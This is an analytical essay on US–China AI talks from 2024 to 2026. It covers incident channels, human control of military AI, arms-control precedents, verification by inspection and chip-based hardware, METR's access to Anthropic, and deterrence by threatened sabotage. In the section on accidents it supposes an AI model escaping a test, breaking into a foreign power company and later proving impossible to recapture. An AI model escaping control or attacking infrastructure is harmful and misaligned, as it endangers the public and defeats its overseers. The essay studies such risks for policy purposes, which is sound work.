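The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, and a State Department official led the American delegation. The two governments issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. They held no second round while President Biden was in office.

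Biden and Xi nevertheless reached an understanding in Lima, Peru, that November. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The leaders also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The matching texts make this the clearest AI commitment the two countries have made to each other, but it is narrow. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, and no leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. The understanding covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack would still be making that decision, even if the warning were false and there were no time to check it. Neither government explained how the other could verify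 its compliance.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, and the two sides agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed the visit for moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports more doubt among specialists about what the new channels would achieve.

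The former American officials in Chow's report supported the talks because Washington could use them to learn about China's advances, risks and weaknesses. Chinese officials could presumably learn something about American laboratories too. Both governments therefore have a reason to attend but also to disclose as little as possible.

Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25 produced the first written result. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it seventh of eight items. The two countries would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

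*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the White House's text on AI beside China's, and the wording is nearly the same. The American text promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese text "in November". They differed more over what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's text calls it AI throughout. The name has no practical effect, but the difference shows that one government's account of what "both sides" agreed may not match the other's.

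Both texts leave out the details that would make the channel useful. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nearly two months later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a shared definition, one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

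The summit set no limit on AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement, but they argued for building a habit of talking before a crisis came. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited other analysts who made a similar case that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

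Progress after the summit was slow. On November 10, more than six weeks later, Bessent said in New York that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). The Straits Times reports that he expected it to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in charge. China's published summary mentioned neither subject. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that his description of the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

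### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both the new rules and Bessent's comment that remote access "has been curtailed".

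*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China did not cancel the meeting or withdraw from the dialogue, although the disputes over chips remained unresolved. This is some evidence that chip controls do not make agreement impossible. However, the talks were about accidents, and nothing China was discussing would have slowed its developers. The controls could still prevent an agreement to slow AI development, because China would be accepting a second restraint in addition to the one America had already imposed.

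Each government described the meeting differently. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails and adds that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, without defining it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", also without details. Yet Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned during the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. He may have meant that he would accept a few rules shared with China but no global ones, though he did not name any specific rules.

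China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication about AI's dangers and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, but describes other points, such as an action plan for the wider relationship, as agreed by both sides. The phrase about human control comes almost word for word from the 2023 initiative, so it was not a new concession.

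The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview. The broadest was that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. A narrower one was that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The narrowest was that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

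The versions differ widely in what they allow. Suppose a general orders an attack and 500 drones then choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the narrowest version because a human was involved in launching the operation, but it would break the broadest version if each choice of target counts as a military decision. Armed forces that want faster drones would find the narrowest version easy to accept.

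*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, and what he described would extend the Lima understanding from nuclear to conventional weapons. But China has not published a promise it could later be held to, and the United States has only Bessent's televised remarks.

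| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | Reported by one side only | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That the talks took place | US concern about misuse; Chinese objections to US restrictions | Any agreed rule, or a date for more talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Little of substance | AI in early warning; conventional weapons; any means of checking |
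| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | US: agreement on the name "super intelligence", and plans to compare tests before release | Which incidents count, who answers, any limit on development |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new AI commitment | US: guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions; China: Xi's call for human control | What the guardrails are; what counts as a major operation |

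The two governments put less in writing over time, even as the spoken claims grew. Judged by what they wrote down, Lima is still the strongest commitment and Shenzhen the weakest, although news reports made Shenzhen sound more ambitious. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why accidents and military control come first

Incident channels are attractive to rivals because a country can gain from warning its rival even if the rival never does the same. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. The United States thinks there is a 5 percent chance that China will take this for an attack and retaliate, in which case the United States would lose 100 points. A prompt warning that removes this danger is therefore worth 5 points. The United States loses perhaps 1 point by admitting the accident, because the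 admission is embarrassing and reveals something about what the model can do. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, this situation requires very little trust, because the United States does better by sending the warning whatever China does about its own accidents.

By the same arithmetic, the channel is likely to fail when the escaped model has left few traces. The chance that China will notice and retaliate may then be only 0.5 percent, which makes a warning worth half a point. That is less than the United States loses by giving it, so the United States keeps quiet. Governments will tend to report accidents that the other side would have discovered anyway and to hide near misses inside their own laboratories, even though the other side would learn most about the danger from those. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cites, suggests starting with technical information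 that reveals nothing sensitive. Governments would give away less by sharing such information, but it would probably also be less useful.

States give up even less by agreeing to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Requiring a president to approve a nuclear strike does not delay the next AI model, and each side benefits if the other's weapons cannot fire through a software error. Agreement is harder for conventional weapons because human control slows them in battle, and a drone that must wait for permission may lose to one that does not. This may be why Bessent's descriptions became narrower as he went on.

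Unlike these agreements, a cap on development takes away some of a country's lead, or its chance of catching up, and a rival gains by breaking it secretly. Bessent made a similar distinction after Shenzhen. He said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His position is consistent, but it means that these agreements do not test whether either country would give anything up.

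The incident channel could still change the race indirectly by changing how much danger governments see. An alert that a model had escaped and could not be recaptured might persuade a doubtful government more than an essay or a summit speech would, especially if it came from a rival with strong reasons to stay silent.

### What followed earlier agreements of this kind

The United States and the Soviet Union moved from measures against accidental nuclear war to limits on weapons in less than eight months. In September 1971 they signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to give advance notice of some missile tests and to improve the hotline they had set up in 1963. In May 1972 they signed a treaty that limited each side to two ballistic missile defence sites, and an interim agreement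 that froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

The accident agreement and the later limits both came out of negotiations on strategic arms that had begun in 1969. The accident agreement came first because the delegations could finish it sooner. It did not cause the limits, though an early success probably helped the delegations to continue. It mattered more that the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in missiles, so a freeze no longer locked it into second place, and that satellites allowed each side to count the other's launchers. The limits still left room for competition, since both countries went on fitting more warheads to each missile.

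The United States and China have a less encouraging record. In 1998 they agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. The two countries agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008 and on rules for encounters between ships and aircraft in 2014. China suspended several military talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

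None of this led to limits on either country's forces. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear stockpile grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Limits were not agreed partly because China was far behind and did not want to freeze its position. Chinese officials also suspected that rules for safe encounters mainly made it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. They could make the same objection to AI guardrails that make the American lead less dangerous without making it smaller.

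The talks of 2026 resemble this second history more than the Soviet one. The accident agreement of 1971 was part of a wider negotiation about limits, but the incident channel is not, and the US president has said that he does not want such limits while his country is ahead. China has its own reason to refuse them until it catches up. One difference between AI and warheads could help. Each improvement in China's models gives Chinese officials more reason to worry about controlling them, whereas a state that falls behind in missiles has no added reason to fear its own.

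## Why agreements between rivals depend on verification

Satellites helped make the 1972 arms limits verifiable. They can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are running models for customers or training a forbidden one. Two governments may therefore refuse a joint slowdown even if both prefer it to a race, because neither can tell whether the other is complying.

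States have usually refused to let rivals inspect their weapons, even though mutual inspection is the obvious way to verify an agreement. Their reasons for refusing also apply to AI.

### The trade-off between inspection and secrecy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states pay for arms races when an agreement could give them the same balance of power for less. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a state that complies can prove it by admitting inspectors. The other part is that inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

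In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, τ the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not succeeded, and *k* the cost of trying. *G* is what the new weapons would add to the arming state's position, and *S* is the most that the other state could offer it for complying. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal can hold if

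[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the state would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the watching state needs to detect only about 17 percent of the unsuccessful ones. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, it needs to detect 44 percent. A state that can arm faster therefore has to be watched more closely by its rival.

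Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, two states could always find a level of inspection that supported a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice, inspections reveal more than cheating. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive of the inspections that followed the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States therefore could not be sure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003.

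Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not rely on arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. The Cold War superpowers likewise mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself. They accepted inspections when the risk to their other secrets seemed small, as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

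Inspectors have to look more closely at anything small, quick to make or similar to a civilian product, and they learn more than they should if other secrets are kept at the same site. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. AI is more like cyber weapons than warships, since the same chips can serve a hospital, a weapons designer or an AI laboratory. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states don't want to give up valuable civilian uses of a technology to control its military ones.

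### What inspectors of AI would have to see

The checks an AI agreement might need differ a good deal in what they would give away.

| Object of the check | What the check could establish | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power each side has, and where | Targets for an attack; in China's case, which chips it obtained despite American controls |
| Large training runs | Whether a run exceeds an agreed size | Training methods, and when to expect the next model |
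| Internal models | Whether a developer has secretly passed a capability limit | An unreleased model's strengths, flaws and military uses |
| Automated research | Whether AI is building its successor faster than the agreement allows | The research methods that give a developer its lead |

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check because they are physical objects that few factories can make. A site with 100,000 advanced chips also draws more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so each year chip counts become a less reliable measure of what a country can build.

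Checks on internal models and automated research would reveal more about compliance, but would also expose more confidential information. Internal models matter because a longer period of secrecy makes cheating more tempting, as Fudenberg and Koh showed with their model. Automated research is probably the hardest to limit. An engineer may use the same model to fix a customer's software and to improve the next model, and an inspector could tell these uses apart only by reading the work.

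### How good the monitoring has to be

Monitoring only has to catch enough violations that cheating is not worth the risk. The following example uses assumed numbers to illustrate this.

Two states have agreed to hold back. Keeping the agreement carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and gives each side 0.6 of the prize that the winner of a race would get. (The two shares can add up to more than 1 because both sides avoid the costs of a race.) Keeping it is therefore worth 0.98 × 0.6, or 0.588. Breaking it starts a race with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The state that breaks it wins the whole prize with probability 0.5 plus a head start, *d*, from the work it did before its rival noticed. Breaking the agreement is worth

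0.8 × (0.5 + *d*),

which is more than 0.588 only if *d* is greater than 0.235. Monitoring has to keep the head start below that.

If secret work adds 4 percentage points a month to the chance of winning, inspectors have nearly six months to notice it. If AI progress doubles in speed, so that secret work adds 8 points a month, they have less than three months. Inspections can also deter violations even if inspectors miss many of them. If a violation gives no head start when caught at once and guarantees victory when missed, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if inspectors miss more than 47 percent of violations.

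These are generous margins, but they shrink under less convenient assumptions.

| Assumption | Largest head start at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Original case | 0.235 |
| The state puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 5 percent | 0.119 |
| The loser of a race keeps 0.2 of the prize | 0.169 |
| The state already has a 65 percent chance of winning an open race | 0.085 |

A government that is ahead and not very worried about the danger needs much closer monitoring than one that is behind and afraid. The two may also disagree about how much inspection is enough, because neither knows exactly how the other sees the danger.

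Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a similar model. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of winning a race at *U*. An agreement is stable if

*U* × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the first to defect wins) < 1.

With a *U* of 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first state to defect has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. Putting the numbers from the illustrative case into their formula gives a limit of 75 percent, or a head start of 0.25. This is slightly looser than 0.235 because their model treats compliance as free of risk.

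Their result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If *U* rises from 1.5 to 2, the limit drops from 74 to 56 percent, and almost any head start makes cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, whereas most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. Correcting this makes cheating more attractive, as the third row of the table shows.

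A state that is behind could offer concessions to bring the leader into an agreement. In an illustrative case, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning expects a payoff of 0.64 from a race and would refuse an agreement worth 0.588. It would accept if its share under the agreement rose from 0.6 to a little over 0.65.

### Checks built into chips

Aarne and Petrie propose using hardware to do part of an inspector's job. In their design, each AI chip shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which can report what the chip has done or block work that breaks an agreed rule. The second processor could confirm, for example, without revealing the data or the code, that a training run stayed under a limit. This would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since the rival would learn little beyond whether the rule was followed.

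*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification tools would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other. They would still have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a flaw in a physical enclosure might be even harder to find. Chinese regulators have already shown similar suspicion, summoning Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

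Rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each device could contain two processors, one made by each bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. International staff would also watch the factories and test random samples. Testing one device in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a chance of over 99 percent if there were 5,000. This would protect well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but poorly against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

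An agreement can rely on chips that report violations or chips that prevent them. If the chips only report violations, both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, and a breach could set off a sudden race. If the chips prevent violations, a state that gets around the restrictions gains a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips are still restricted.

No internationally trusted version of this hardware exists, and the world already has a large stock of chips without it. Aarne and Petrie think developers could build a basic system fairly quickly from existing security technology, but that high assurance would take longer. Chip companies might accept modestly higher costs. Governments would find it harder to accept an outside body's control over machines that their armed forces and economies depend on.

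### Inspectors in data centres

Human inspectors could start sooner at known sites, where they could count the chips, measure the electricity supply and check whether the wiring would allow a very large training run. These checks would not show what the chips were computing, and inspectors would need help from intelligence agencies or records of chip sales to find a secret site.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement that would rely heavily on verification. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, while people kept access to today's AI applications. The limit on training would be easier to check than the limit on research, because the latter would cover ideas and small experiments that need neither a large facility nor many chips.

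Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. They regard the three as complementary and find some mechanisms more mature than others. They think turning these mechanisms into arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

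Neither the United States nor China has agreed to admit the other's inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the concerns that could disrupt even the AI safety talks the two countries agreed to in May. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that China should be more reluctant, because inspections endanger more secrets in a closed state than in one where the press already reports on companies and the armed forces. But American data centres also hold model weights that competitors would like to steal, and some do military work.

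Rivals that refuse an agreement may later accept one. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by the New Books Network, argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

Placing evaluators inside companies is the only one of these checks already in use at a frontier developer. Evaluators can see things that no satellite or chip counter could, but they depend on the company for access. Anthropic, which had publicly offered such access, gave METR about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included details of training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews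 with staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself was probably the main reason. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

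Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. But it reported finding no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind that finding.

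The access uncovered something the public could not have learned otherwise. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

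Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This reason is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same. Anthropic may have had other reasons for secrecy, as it was about to list its shares, but it let METR publish an embarrassing conclusion a few weeks before the listing.

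Rivalry therefore limited oversight of a company that had invited it. METR partly solved this problem by reviewing the confidential material and publishing only its judgment, but this helps only people who trust METR, as other American developers might. The Chinese government has little reason to rely on an American nonprofit that Anthropic can refuse access to, and the US government would be no more willing to accept a Chinese evaluator's judgment of DeepSeek. An international version would need inspectors with full access whom both governments trusted to keep almost all of what they saw confidential.

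Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let Congress, rather than the company, decide what lawmakers see, but it would not help the Chinese government with verification.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

States that cannot inspect each other might still deter a race with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a state would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive advantage. The state could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain by racing for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,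 after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers. Fudenberg and Koh note that in 2026 the AI Futures Project outlined a similar way to sustain US–China cooperation.

The idea is appealing because a threat needs no treaty or inspectors, but the state making it must know when its rival is getting close. METR was uncertain how fast Anthropic was moving even after 11 weeks inside the company, and a foreign intelligence service would usually see less. A state may therefore wait too long for proof or attack a harmless project on suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies can learn a good deal, and they want governments to make their red lines and likely responses clear in advance. Agreed red lines would help only where a rival can observe that they have been crossed.

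Sabotage also has to work well enough to justify the risk. Suppose a state sees a 40 percent chance that its rival's project will lead to permanent domination, which it counts as a loss of 100 points. Sabotage would cut that chance to 20 percent, reducing the expected loss by 20 points. It would also carry a 10 percent risk of a war that the state counts as a loss of 150 points, adding an expected loss of 15. The attack is worthwhile, so the threat is believable. If the rival keeps backup copies and spreads its work over several sites, sabotage might cut the chance of domination only to 30 percent. The attack would then reduce the expected loss by 10 points while still adding 15, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

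Supporters can answer that frontier training still needs huge data centres, which are hard to bury or move, and that a state can attack them more than once. This argument is fair while development depends on a few sites, but it is weaker once a rival has finished and copied the model it needs.

The most serious objection to a policy built on threats is the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman warn that racing could lead to an attack on the leader, and a policy of threats carries the same danger. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would be an attack by one nuclear power on another's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will stop at covert sabotage, and they recommend building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But a government that discovered the sabotage might still escalate.

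The threat of sabotage could also make verification harder. Declaring where chips are located helps inspectors but also gives a rival a list of targets. A state that expects sabotage has reason to refuse inspection, harden its sites and hide its best work, which would leave its rival with less information and more cause to strike early. The 1972 limits on missile defences eased a similar problem by leaving each superpower partly exposed to the other's missiles. Under a comparable AI agreement, both countries would promise not to hide or fortify their largest data centres, and each would need to verify the other's compliance.
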